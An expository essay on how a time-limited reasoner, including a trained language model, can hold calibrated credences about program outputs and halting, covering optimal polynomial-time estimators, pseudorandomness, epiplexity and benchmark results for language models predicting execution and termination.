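The theorems about logical inductors guarantee nothing about an inductor's credences on any particular day. A reasoner with a deadline needs a standard that accounts for the available time. One such standard applies the laws of probability only to what the reasoner has time to prove. Another compares the reasoner's credences with those of every other fast algorithm.

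### Probability laws for a limited reasoner

The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed the first of these in 2004. He limited the set of sentences and the amount of deduction, and applied the ordinary laws of probability only to logical relations that the reasoner can prove within those limits. B must be at least as probable as A if the reasoner can prove that A implies B, but the laws don't require this if every proof exceeds those limits.

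Suppose a reasoner can run any program for 1,000 steps and make short deductions. If a program halts in that time, the reasoner must give halting a credence of 1. If the program is still running, the reasoner's credence that it halts within 3,000 steps must be at least its credence that it halts within 2,000, because a one-line proof shows that halting within 2,000 steps implies halting within 3,000. The reasoner doesn't have to know whether either claim is true, although running the program for 2,000 more steps would settle both.

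These laws still permit very bad credences. The reasoner could assign 0.99 to both claims for every program still running, even if nearly all such programs run forever. Choosing among the permitted credences requires evidence about how similar questions turn out.

### The best estimate a fast algorithm can make

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) starts with a bet. A car passes with the license plate 7614829, and a friend offers 10 to 1 odds that the number isn't prime. About one number in 16 of this size is prime. Mental arithmetic rules out the factors 2, 3 and 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4 and raises it to about 24%. (Kosoy and Appel round earlier and get 22%.) At those odds, the bet is worth taking. The bet loses because the number is 271 × 28,099, but 24% was a sensible estimate for someone with only a few seconds.

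A little more time would have made the credence less accurate. Dividing by every prime up to 269 finds no factor, and about 60% of numbers of this size that pass those tests are prime, so the credence that this one is prime rises to about 60%. Dividing by the next prime, 271, shows that it is composite. Each credence is calibrated for its own time budget, even though the credences move away from the truth before reaching it.

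Kosoy and Appel turn this into a standard for populations of questions. For each size k, a probability distribution supplies questions x, each with a correct answer f(x) of 1 or 0. An efficient algorithm answers within a number of steps limited by some fixed power of k. An efficient algorithm P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every efficient rival Q,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k),$$

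where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than $1/k^c$ for every c. No efficient rival can therefore have a noticeably better expected Brier score on large questions. Like the logical induction criterion, this standard guarantees nothing at any particular size.

An optimal estimator is nearly calibrated. Suppose a share α of the questions get estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, and these estimates are too high by δ on average. A rival could copy P but subtract δ from each of them, which would lower the overall squared error by $\alpha\delta^2$. This can't exceed ε, so the bias δ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$. If ε is 0.0001 and the group contains 1% of the questions, the bias could be as large as 0.1, so the guarantee is weak for rare groups. (The full proof allows the rival a short hint for each size, from which it reads an approximate value of δ.)

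If someone can quickly generate questions together with their answers, an optimal estimator exists, at least in a looser sense that allows a larger ε. Kosoy and Appel's construction, for a time limit of K steps, works as follows:

1. Generate about $(\log K)^2$ questions with known answers.
2. Run every program of up to about $\log K$ bits on all of them, for at most K steps each, and add up its squared errors.
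3. Use the program with the smallest total to answer the new question.

With K = 1,024, there are 2,047 programs of up to ten bits and about 100 sample questions, so the search takes at most about 210 million steps. But ten bits is too short for a useful program, and reaching programs of 100 bits would require K to be about $2^{100}$. Training a neural network also selects a predictor by its errors on labeled examples. Gradient descent makes the search feasible, but without a proof that no other efficient predictor would do better.

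An optimal estimator in this looser sense exists for any population, even for programs with no time limit, if it is given a short hint for each size. The hint is the best short program for that size. For halting, there may be no general algorithm that finds the hint, much as nobody knows which lookup table correctly lists the programs that halt.

The standard is much less helpful if each size has only one question, such as whether one particular program halts. At every size, either the estimator that always outputs 1 or the one that always outputs 0 makes no error. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as each of them, so its error must be negligible. If no efficient algorithm achieves this, no optimal estimator exists without hints. Limited time therefore gives a well-defined best credence only for a question drawn from a population.

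### Bits that look like coin tosses

For some populations, the optimal estimator answers 1/2 every time. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient algorithm G that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. In the definition that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use, s is a random seed of k bits, u is a string of n coin tosses, and every efficient test D must satisfy

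$$\big|\Pr[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr[D(u)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon(k)$$

for some negligible ε.

Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to a condition on prediction: no efficient algorithm that sees the earlier bits can guess the next one noticeably better than chance. The proof has two directions:

1. Suppose a predictor guesses some bit correctly with probability 1/2 + g. A test can run the predictor and accept the string if the guess is right. It accepts coin tosses half the time and the generator's strings more often, so it tells them apart.
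2. Suppose a test accepts the generator's strings more often than coin tosses, by a margin g. Start with n coin tosses and replace them one by one with the generator's bits. Together the n replacements raise the chance of acceptance by g, so at least one of them raises it by g/n or more. To predict the bit at that position, guess it at random, fill the remaining positions with coin tosses, and run the test. Keep the guess if the test accepts, and reverse it otherwise. The result is right with probability at least 1/2 + g/n.

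The same limit applies to credences. Suppose a predictor's credence c that the next bit is 1 has an expected squared error of 1/4 − g. If it guesses 1 with probability c and 0 otherwise, its chance of being wrong is the average distance between c and the bit, which is at most $\sqrt{1/4-g}$ and so at most 1/2 − g. It would then guess correctly with probability at least 1/2 + g, which Yao's result rules out for an efficient predictor without the seed unless g is negligible. Such a predictor can therefore do at most negligibly better than always giving a credence of 1/2.

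Anyone who knows the k-bit seed can compute the bit with certainty. Given unlimited time, an observer can usually work out the seed from slightly more than k bits of output by trying every possible seed. For a 128-bit seed, a computer that tried a billion billion seeds per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all.

If a program contains its own seed, a predictor can read it and run the generator. But the text of a program can also determine an answer that is hard to extract. A one-way function f is quick to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that gives a randomly produced output, except with negligible probability. Suppose f is one-to-one, and a programmer picks two random k-bit strings, x and r. The programmer writes a program that contains r and f(x), but not x:

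- The program tries every k-bit string until it finds x.
- It counts the positions at which x and r both have a 1.
- It halts if the count is odd and loops forever if it is even.

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that no efficient algorithm can guess this parity noticeably better than chance. Kosoy and Appel show that the constant 1/2 is then an optimal estimator of it, so 1/2 is the best credence an efficient predictor can have that the program halts. The programmer, who chose x, knows the answer immediately and can produce any number of correctly labeled examples. Training on them doesn't help, because generating the examples and training on them would together be an efficient algorithm, and Goldreich and Levin's result covers all of those.

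These conclusions depend on unproved hardness assumptions. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, and nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. The December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it names no algorithms. Doubt about a generator doesn't by itself change the right credence in its next bit. Someone who suspects that a prediction method exists but doesn't have one still has no reason to favor 0 or 1, even if somebody else could do better.

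A method for breaking pseudorandom generators can also be used for learning. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a 1993 result of this kind by Avrim Blum and colleagues. It concerns lists of several random inputs followed by the outputs of a function chosen at random from some family. If an efficient test can tell such lists from random bits, Yao's argument turns the test into a predictor of the function's output on a new input. The predictor may be only slightly better than chance, but it works for most functions in the family. If no efficient learner can predict even this well, the lists are pseudorandom.

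### Separating structure from noise

A trained network's loss can stay high because the data look random to any fast predictor, or because the network hasn't yet learned a pattern that is there. Finzi and colleagues define two quantities to separate what a bounded observer can learn from what it can't. Let X be random data of n bits. A model M is a program that can, within T(n) steps, calculate the probability of any possible data or draw a sample. Among these models, choose the one that minimizes

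$$|M| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{M(X)}\right],$$

where |M| is the model's length in bits and the second term is its expected log loss. The expected loss of this best model is the time-bounded entropy of the data. The model's length is their epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this time budget can extract.

A thousand coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about 1,000 bits and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can give every string the same probability. Both quantities are small for a string that is equally likely to be 0101... or 1010..., because one bit is enough to distinguish the two. If a generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits, an observer with unlimited time has only 128 bits of uncertainty about the output. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for efficient observers and long enough seeds, the output of a pseudorandom generator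 has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Nobody can search through all possible models, so both quantities were estimated by training neural networks. In the simpler of the two estimation methods, epiplexity is roughly the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. The area is small if the loss never falls or falls immediately, and large if it keeps falling for a long time. This measures what a particular kind of network learned, which may differ from what the best program could learn.

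In one experiment with elementary cellular automata, Finzi and colleagues trained networks to take a random starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | fell quickly to its best value | low | low |
| 30 | made no progress | high | low |
| 54 | fell slowly as training continued | medium | high |

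Rule 15 has a simple shortcut. A cell's new state is the opposite of its left neighbor's old state, so after 48 steps the reversals cancel and each cell has the same state as the cell 48 places to its left had at the start (wrapping around if the row's ends are joined). Rule 54 produces moving structures that a network can partly learn to follow.

A short program that runs rule 30 would predict the output in this experiment perfectly, even though the output was effectively noise to these networks. Forty-eight steps on 64 cells take 3,072 cell updates, which an ordinary computer can do in a tiny fraction of a second. Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30's output as inherently intractable to predict with limited computation, which is too strong for this experiment.

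Their other experiments confirm that a network can learn rule 30. With only eight steps, it learned to predict the final row from the starting row as well as possible. Predicting the starting row from the final one was harder for the same pairs of rows, and the loss stayed above the theoretical minimum.

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells but hid the first h cells of the starting row from the network. There are $2^h$ ways to fill in the hidden cells. A predictor can run the rule on all of them and, as it sees each cell of the final row, discard those that don't match. The network's total loss on the final row approached h bits, the amount that the hidden cells contribute, but the computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with the network trying every possibility, although the loss curves don't prove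 that it did.

The experiment separates two sources of uncertainty. With h = 5, no amount of computation can remove the five bits of uncertainty about the hidden cells. Any loss above five bits is logical uncertainty, which more computation could remove. A single credence of 0.5 can come from either source, so improving a predictor requires knowing whether it needs more information or more time.

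### Serial steps and written work

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can process all the tokens at the same time but needs the previous layer's output, so the number of layers limits how many calculations in a row can contribute to one output token. A longer program has more tokens, so the network does more calculations in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same.

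A network with a fixed number of layers can't follow a program in a single pass if the program has a long enough chain of dependent steps and no shortcut. A single layer can, however, combine several steps. In an elementary cellular automaton, a cell's state four steps later depends on nine starting cells, which have only 512 possible patterns. A hypothetical 12-layer network could in principle advance 48 steps by learning a table of these patterns at every layer. The failure to predict Rule 30 at 48 steps may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding suitable weights rather than a strict limit of depth.

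Writing down intermediate results removes the fixed limit. Each token the network writes becomes part of its input, so a later pass through the layers can build on it. A network that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer can carry out a chain of calculations up to about 1,000 times as long as it could in a single pass. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) proves that transformers with written intermediate steps can simulate two common random number generators, including the Mersenne Twister. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training finds them.

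Finzi and colleagues compared two networks on rule 54, one that predicted the final row directly and one that wrote out the intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct network did better, probably because the other didn't have enough to work through all the steps. As its computing budget grew, the direct network's predictions gradually improved and its epiplexity rose. Above a certain budget, the network that wrote out the rows suddenly became much better, and its epiplexity dropped sharply.

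They think this network had learned the rule itself, which is short and gives exact answers if applied enough times. The direct network instead had to learn many facts about moving structures and their collisions. A smaller time budget can therefore require a longer program, because the predictor has to replace computation with stored knowledge.

Writing out the work takes time and can introduce errors. Writing out 48 rows of 64 cells means writing 3,072 cells. If a network gets each cell right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it has about a 5% chance of making no mistake. At 0.9999, the chance is about 74%. A network should therefore assign a probability near 1 to its final row only if it assigns a probability very close to 1 to every step or can check its work.

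Writing out intermediate steps doesn't help if the program takes far more steps than the predictor can write. A predictor that can write 100,000 tokens still needs a shortcut, a proof or a statistical estimate to predict a program that runs for a trillion steps.

### Transformers that learn random number generators

Many generators in everyday software aren't meant to be secure, and their output can look random without being hard to predict. The simplest are linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the last by

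$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m .$$

With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a starting value of 7, the sequence is 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, and then it repeats. The numbers alternate between odd and even, so the last binary digit repeats every two steps. The last two binary digits repeat every four steps, and the last three every eight.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on such sequences and tested them on unseen values of a and c. The networks learned to predict sequences with a fixed modulus m of up to $2^{32}$. For m = 2,048, a single layer was enough. Its accuracy jumped each time the count of numbers it had seen reached a power of two (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). The researchers attribute the jumps to the repeating digits, because after $2^k$ numbers the network can look back $2^k$ places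 and copy the last k digits. It then has to work out only the higher digits, which follow a simpler pattern at that spacing.

If the modulus was also new, the networks needed at least three layers. They first estimated the modulus from the sequence and then used its prime factors to predict the next number. This worked for moduli up to $2^{16}$.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) then studied permuted congruential generators, which hide the state $x_t$ and output only a scrambled part of it. The networks again learned to predict sequences with new values of a and c, for moduli from $2^{14}$ to $2^{22}$. For moduli of $2^{20}$ or more, training failed within the available budget unless the network had first learned to predict sequences with a smaller modulus.

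A related test used a linear generator with a modulus of $2^{16}$ that revealed only the top bit of each number. After about 256 bits, the network predicted the next bit with 95% accuracy. If its credences were calibrated, its Brier score would be at most 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for someone who sees no pattern and always assigns a probability of 0.5. Failing to see a pattern justifies a credence of 0.5 for the time being, but it is weak evidence that no efficient predictor can do better.

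These networks haven't broken a cryptographic generator, and they were trained on many sequences from the same type of generator they were tested on, about four million in the largest training set. To predict a new sequence with 90% accuracy, they needed about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{m}$ of its numbers as input, where $m$ is the generator's modulus. For a modulus of $2^{22}$, that is 1,024 numbers. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical computing library, belongs to the same family and has a modulus of $2^{128}$. If the trend continued that far, a network would need $2^{63}$ numbers, which would take up about 74 billion gigabytes. A different method might need far fewer, because the trend describes how these transformers learned and isn't a proven limit on prediction.

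## How well trained language models predict execution and termination

The networks that learned to predict rule 54 or a random number generator were each trained on a single type of process. Developers train language models on many kinds of programs, and can also train them on records of what those programs do when they run.

### Training on execution traces

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights that anyone can download for research. The team trained it on execution traces as well as ordinary text and code. A trace alternates between the values of a program's local variables and the line of Python that runs next. For example, if a function sets y to x + 1 and returns y, and it is called with x = 3, the trace records that x is 3, then the line that sets y, then that y is 4, then the return line and the returned value.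 Values that haven't changed appear as an ellipsis to save space.

The training data includes traces of more than 120 million functions, as well as traces from programming competitions and from the tests of real software projects. Given the source code and a starting point, the model learns to predict every later set of values and every later line. It therefore has to learn both what each line does and which line runs next, for example whether a loop repeats.

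In a comparison using smaller models, adding traces to the training data raised accuracy on CruxEval, a test of predicting the outputs of short Python functions, from 44.6% to 73.9%. The traces barely changed how often the model fixed bugs in real software (18.6% without them and 18.4% with them), so a model can get much better at predicting execution without getting better at repairing code.

The full-size model predicted 67% of the CruxEval outputs correctly when it had to answer immediately, 88% when it wrote out the whole trace first, and 94% when it first reasoned in ordinary language. Working in writing before answering helped, as it did for the network that wrote out rule 54's intermediate rows. The ordinary-language reasoning was also longer, averaging 1,164 tokens compared with 497 for a trace.

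### What finite traces leave out

A finite trace can show that a program halts on one input, but a trace that ends while the program is still running doesn't show that the program runs forever. Traces also can't cover every input if there are infinitely many. A model that predicts termination has to get the answer from the program's text, even if it learned what the text means from traces.

The Meta team tested this on 230 small Python programs, half of which terminate on every input. A model that claimed non-termination had to name an input on which the program would run forever. The claim counted as correct if the program was non-terminating and was still running on that input after five seconds. This is slightly generous, since the program might halt later on that input and run forever only on a different one.

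The Code World Model correctly predicted termination for about 94% of 230 small programs. Undecidability concerns all programs, so it was no reason to expect failure on these, though the team had expected the task to be hard because of it. Trace training doesn't explain the result, because Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size, also scored about 94%. Both models needed to reason before answering. When they answered immediately, they scored 37% and 49%, below the 50% they would have scored by always answering "terminates".

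The team also warns that in real software, terminating loops outnumber non-terminating ones by hundreds or thousands to one. Suppose a model classifies 94% of each kind correctly, and there are 1,000 terminating programs for every non-terminating one. It would wrongly flag about 60 of the 1,000 as non-terminating, and it would catch the one that really is non-terminating 94% of the time. Only about 1.5% of its warnings would be right.

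### Accuracy on longer runs

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, gave the Code World Model programs in which every line rearranges the values of five variables. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 lines, usually because the model copied the next line of the program incorrectly, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model had the right final values 90% of the time after 128 lines.

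If errors at different steps were independent, 90% accuracy after 128 steps would mean about 99.92% accuracy per step and about a 1 in 3,800 chance of getting through 10,000 steps without an error. But errors aren't always independent. Rahmani also nested functions that change strings of text, choosing ones that the model got right about 95% of the time individually. If errors were independent, the model would get five nested functions right 79% of the time, but it got only 25% right. Rahmani's explanation is that a small change to a string can completely change how it divides into tokens, which makes the next step harder.

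Newer models also do worse on longer runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) used 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each program had one input that led to a shorter run and another that led to a longer one. Without executing code, the models had to predict the final output for both inputs and, for the longer run, the values of some variables during a loop and just after it.

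| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values during the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

The number of steps may not be the only cause, because a different input also changes which branches the program takes, how large its numbers get and how long the answer is. Chen and colleagues found no clear effect of run length after accounting for the model, the task and the largest amount of data the program held in memory. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), accuracy fell only weakly as the number of decisions along a run increased, and for Gemini it rose.

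A long run can also have a shortcut. One program in the test by Chen and colleagues reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates a total at each character. The longer input is 01 repeated 501 times. After k repetitions the total is k(k + 1), so the output is 501 × 502, or 251,502. A model that finds this formula can answer correctly without following the loop's 1,002 rounds, so its answer would not show that it can follow them. In contrast, the best of seven model settings answered only 6 of 120 questions correctly on 30 inputs to a complicated routine from a library for analyzing networks, and the other six answered none correctly.

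*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes training models to predict the program's state after a debugger command, such as running on to a chosen line, instead of after every line. This can shorten the written trace, but the model has to compute the skipped steps without writing them out.

### The termination test on C programs

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of termination prediction. It uses 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools. About 66% of the programs terminate, which here means that they halt for every possible input.

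The models could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". If they answered "does not terminate", they also had to supply a witness, which is a checkable proof that the program can run forever. The witness was a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program could repeat endlessly. A verification tool called UAutomizer then checked it.

The researchers used the competition's scoring rule:

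| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

The scoring rule penalizes a missed endless loop most heavily, because developers might release the faulty program. One such error cancels the points from 16 correct "terminates" answers.

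### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a predictor has credence p that a program terminates. The expected score for answering "terminates" is

$$2p - 32(1-p),$$

which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 0.941. With a lower credence, "unknown" is a better answer than "terminates". A predictor whose "terminates" answers are right 94% of the time would lose slightly more on its errors than it gained.

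For "does not terminate", let q be the credence in non-termination and v the chance that the witness is valid if the verdict is right. The expected score is

$$vq - 16(1-q),$$

which is positive only if q is above 16/(16 + v). If every witness were valid, this would again be about 0.941. The best model in the study produced a valid witness for only about 41% of its correct verdicts, which raises the threshold to about 0.975. A predictor with that success rate should therefore answer "unknown" whenever its credence in termination is between 0.025 and 0.941.

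A predictor that uses only the base rate assigns each program a 0.66 probability of terminating. It should always answer "unknown", which scores zero. Always answering "terminates" would lose almost 10 points per program on average.

Sultan and colleagues told the models which errors carried the largest penalties and recommended answering "unknown" when in doubt, but they didn't give the point values, so the models couldn't calculate these thresholds. The scoring rule also isn't proper for credences, since a correct "terminates" earns 2 points whether the predictor's credence was 0.95 or 0.9999.

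### How the models compared with the tools

The study gives each model's score for a single answer and for a vote among ten answers. It also gives an F1 score for each class. F1 combines two measures, the share of the class's programs that the model identified and the share of the model's verdicts for that class that were right. A perfect F1 score is 1.

| Model | Score, one answer | Score, ten-answer vote | F1, terminating | F1, non-terminating | Valid witnesses |
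|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| Code World Model | 1,491 | 3,129 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 27.3% |

(The F1 scores are for single answers, and the last column is the share of correct "does not terminate" verdicts that came with a valid witness.)

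The three best tools in the 2025 competition were PROTON with 3,685 of a possible 4,079 points, UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, although neither was built specifically for termination analysis.

This comparison is only approximate. The tools had 15 minutes of processor time per program, while the models ran on different hardware and answered each question repeatedly. The models' scores may also be slightly too low, because the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers validates it, but Sultan and colleagues used only one.

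The programs are public, so the models could have seen them in training. The researchers think memorization is an unlikely explanation, partly because renaming functions and variables in a related test didn't reduce accuracy.

Every model scored lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly called terminating averaged 13,492 tokens, compared with 4,422 for those it correctly called terminating. This effect differs from the one in the tests of longer runs, since a short program can run for a very long time. GPT-5 made almost no errors on simple loops, arrays and recursion, but failed on about 15% of one large group of multithreaded programs.

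### Voting turns disagreement into "unknown"

For the vote, the researchers drew 10 of a model's 20 answers for each program and ignored any "unknown" answers. If the remaining answers all agreed, that was the verdict, and if they disagreed, the verdict was "unknown".

Suppose a model answers "terminates" 90% of the time and "does not terminate" 10% of the time when asked about a program, with each answer independent. All ten answers will be "terminates" with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so a vote that requires unanimity will give "unknown" about 65% of the time. If a model is wrong in 30% of its answers about a program, all ten will be wrong about 6 times in a million. Voting therefore removes nearly all errors that vary from one answer to the next, but it can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

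The share of "unknown" verdicts rose from 0.5% to 3% for GPT-5, from 0.3% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 2% to 23% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B gained 2,670 points because so many of its heavily penalized errors became "unknown", but its F1 score for non-terminating programs fell from 0.78 to 0.59 because F1 counts "unknown" as an error. The vote improved its decisions about when to answer but not its ability to analyze programs.

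Ten matching answers show that the model is consistent, but they don't establish that its verdict is more than 94% likely to be right. Measuring how often such verdicts are correct would require comparing them with known answers.

### A right verdict without a proof

GPT-5 recognized nearly all the non-terminating programs but gave a valid proof less than half the time. All its witnesses had the required structure, but the checker rejected most of them because their graphs didn't describe a valid endless run of the program.

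The gap was much smaller on short programs. Sultan and colleagues selected 40 non-terminating programs with at most two inputs and asked models for either a graph or a formula stating exactly which inputs cause an endless run. On its first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid graph 80% of the time and the right formula 87%. For 40 other programs with products or squares, it gave the right formula 77% of the time. The researchers checked each formula against one written by people, so a right formula identifies the inputs that cause an endless run but doesn't by itself prove that the program never stops on them.

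Models could earn the 2 points for a "terminates" answer without giving a proof, so the study doesn't show how often they could have proved it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that ability in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*. A ranking function is a quantity that falls each time a loop repeats and can't keep falling forever, so its existence proves that the loop ends.

One of their examples repeats while x is positive. Each round subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If x starts at 10 and y at −2, x rises to 13 before it starts to fall, so x alone doesn't work as a ranking function. The proof needs two phases. As long as y is zero or negative, −y falls each round, so this phase must end. After that y is positive, so x falls each round until the loop stops. (The proof assumes that the numbers never exceed what the computer can store.)

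The RAINFALL system has a language model insert a proposed ranking function into the program. Automatic checks then verify that the model hasn't otherwise changed the program and that the function works. If a check fails, the model receives the error or a counterexample and tries again, with up to six attempts in all. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 terminating C programs, 302 of them on the first attempt. PROTON 2.1, which won the 2026 competition's termination category, proved termination for 311 of the same programs. Between them, the two systems proved termination for 346.

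On a subset of 170 programs, the system proved 163 with GPT-5.5 and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7. We can't compare these rates directly with GPT-5's 41%, because the tasks differ and all of these programs terminate. But a checker makes the model's reliability much less important, because the model can try again after a wrong proposal.

### Later models still miss endless runs

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on several kinds of SV-COMP question, including whether programs terminate, for which it used 50 terminating and 50 non-terminating programs. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 had an accuracy of 98.5% on the terminating programs and 89% on the non-terminating ones. Its accuracy fell to 70% on non-terminating programs of more than 100 lines, but there were only about ten of these.

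Some models do well on terminating programs mainly because they nearly always answer "terminates". Mistral Large 3 correctly classified all terminating programs but only 47.5% of the non-terminating ones. GPT-OSS 120B had the opposite bias and correctly classified every non-terminating program but only 76.5% of the terminating ones.

About half of the models' wrong "terminates" answers came from confusing "can terminate" with "must terminate", according to a classification by Claude Opus 4.7. A model might find an input for which the program halts and overlook another for which it doesn't.

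One program in the test starts with any whole number from 0 to $2^{32} - 1$ and subtracts 2 until it reaches 0. An odd number never reaches 0, because it gets down to 1 and then wraps around to $2^{32} - 1$, which is also odd. Mistral Large 3 described the wrap-around correctly but concluded that the program would still reach 0. The odd-or-even analyzer described earlier can prove that the program never reaches 0 from an odd number.

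### Compact rules for six-state machines

Language models can also look for a shorter description of a long run. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, present a Google DeepMind system that does this for small Turing machines whose halting is unresolved. It has four stages:

1. **Finding patterns.** A simulator runs the machine for five million steps. A program describes each tape as blocks of repeated symbols and selects the most common arrangements of blocks.
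2. **Conjecturing a rule.** Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a short program that predicts the next block lengths from the current ones. It can also start the machine on tapes of its own choosing. The conjecture advances only if it predicts every recorded change correctly.
3. **Drafting a proof.** The same model writes an ordinary mathematical proof of each part of the rule, evaluates it and revises it.
4. **Checking the proof.** A Gemini agent has up to 72 hours to turn the draft into a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. It may correct the rule but can't change the definition of the machine.

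The Turing machine Antihydra illustrates why the second stage needs more than a recording of the run. In the recorded data, its counter rises by 2 or falls by 1 and the machine never halts, so a rule based only on these data would let the counter fall to −1 and continue. The model can discover that the machine halts there by starting it on a tape where the next round would take the counter below 0. A simulation from a blank tape might never reach this case.

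The researchers applied the system to 1,094 unresolved six-state machines. It found and proved exact rules for eleven that nobody had previously analyzed in this way. A more general research agent that used Gemini 3.8 Flash found most of the eleven in a follow-up search. The researchers provisionally call all eleven Cryptids. Their definition requires only an exact, compact rule and an unresolved halting question, so the busy beaver community may not agree that each question is hard.

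For one of these machines, two numbers a and b describe the tape, starting at a = 0 and b = 9. The next pairs are (4, 6), (7, 12), (7, 30), (1, 75) and (36, 12). The machine halts if b − 2a is ever −1 or 1, or if it is 12 or 14 while a is above 0. In the pair (7, 30), b − 2a is 16, which is 2 above a value that would make the machine halt.

The Lean proof guarantees that the rule matches the machine at every stage, but it doesn't establish whether b − 2a will ever take a halting value. Following the rule is much faster than running the machine, but it too can only confirm that the machine halts, not that it never will.

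In 1972 Conway proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a sequence will reach 1 for a class of rules that generalize the Collatz problem. His proof doesn't rule out settling each of the eleven machines individually. Researchers can use the machines' exact rules to make probability estimates like the one for Antihydra, and the rules also give them a smaller problem to solve if they want a proof.

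## Testing calibration when some programs never yield an answer

A weather forecaster who gives rain a 10% chance finds out the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained about a tenth of the time. Credences about halting are harder to grade. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does, but if it runs forever, nobody may ever find a proof of that.

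### A range instead of a score

In a hypothetical example, a predictor gives each of 1,000 programs a 10% chance of halting. After a year, 60 have halted, researchers have proved that 700 never will, and 240 are unresolved. The true share that halts is between 6%, if none of the 240 ever halts, and 30%, if they all do. The predictor's 10% is in this range, and it is exactly right if 40 of the 240 eventually halt.

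The range is still narrow enough to reject some predictors. One that gave all these programs 50%, or all of them 3%, is badly calibrated on them whatever the unresolved ones do. The first predictor's Brier score also has a range, from 0.058 if none of the unresolved programs halts to 0.25 if they all do.

Sometimes we can rank two predictors without knowing the true share. A credence of 10% has a better Brier score than one of 60% whenever the true share is below 35%, as it must be here. But 10% beats 20% only if the share is below 15%, so the ranking of those two depends on the unresolved programs.

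Running the programs for longer can only raise the lower end of the range, and only proofs of non-halting can reduce the upper end. If the researchers had run the programs without looking for proofs, the range would have been 6% to 100%. Simulation alone can therefore show that a predictor's credences are too low but not that they are too high, so a predictor that gave every program a 99% chance of halting would pass the test.

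### Dropping the unresolved programs

Scoring only the 760 settled programs can make a credence that is too low look too high. Of these programs, 60 halted, or 7.9%, so the predictor's 10% looks slightly high. But suppose 140 of the 240 unresolved programs will eventually halt, after runs too long for anyone to watch. Then 200 of the 1,000 programs halt, or 20%, which is twice the predictor's credence. Lowering that credence to 7.9% to match the settled programs would make it less accurate.

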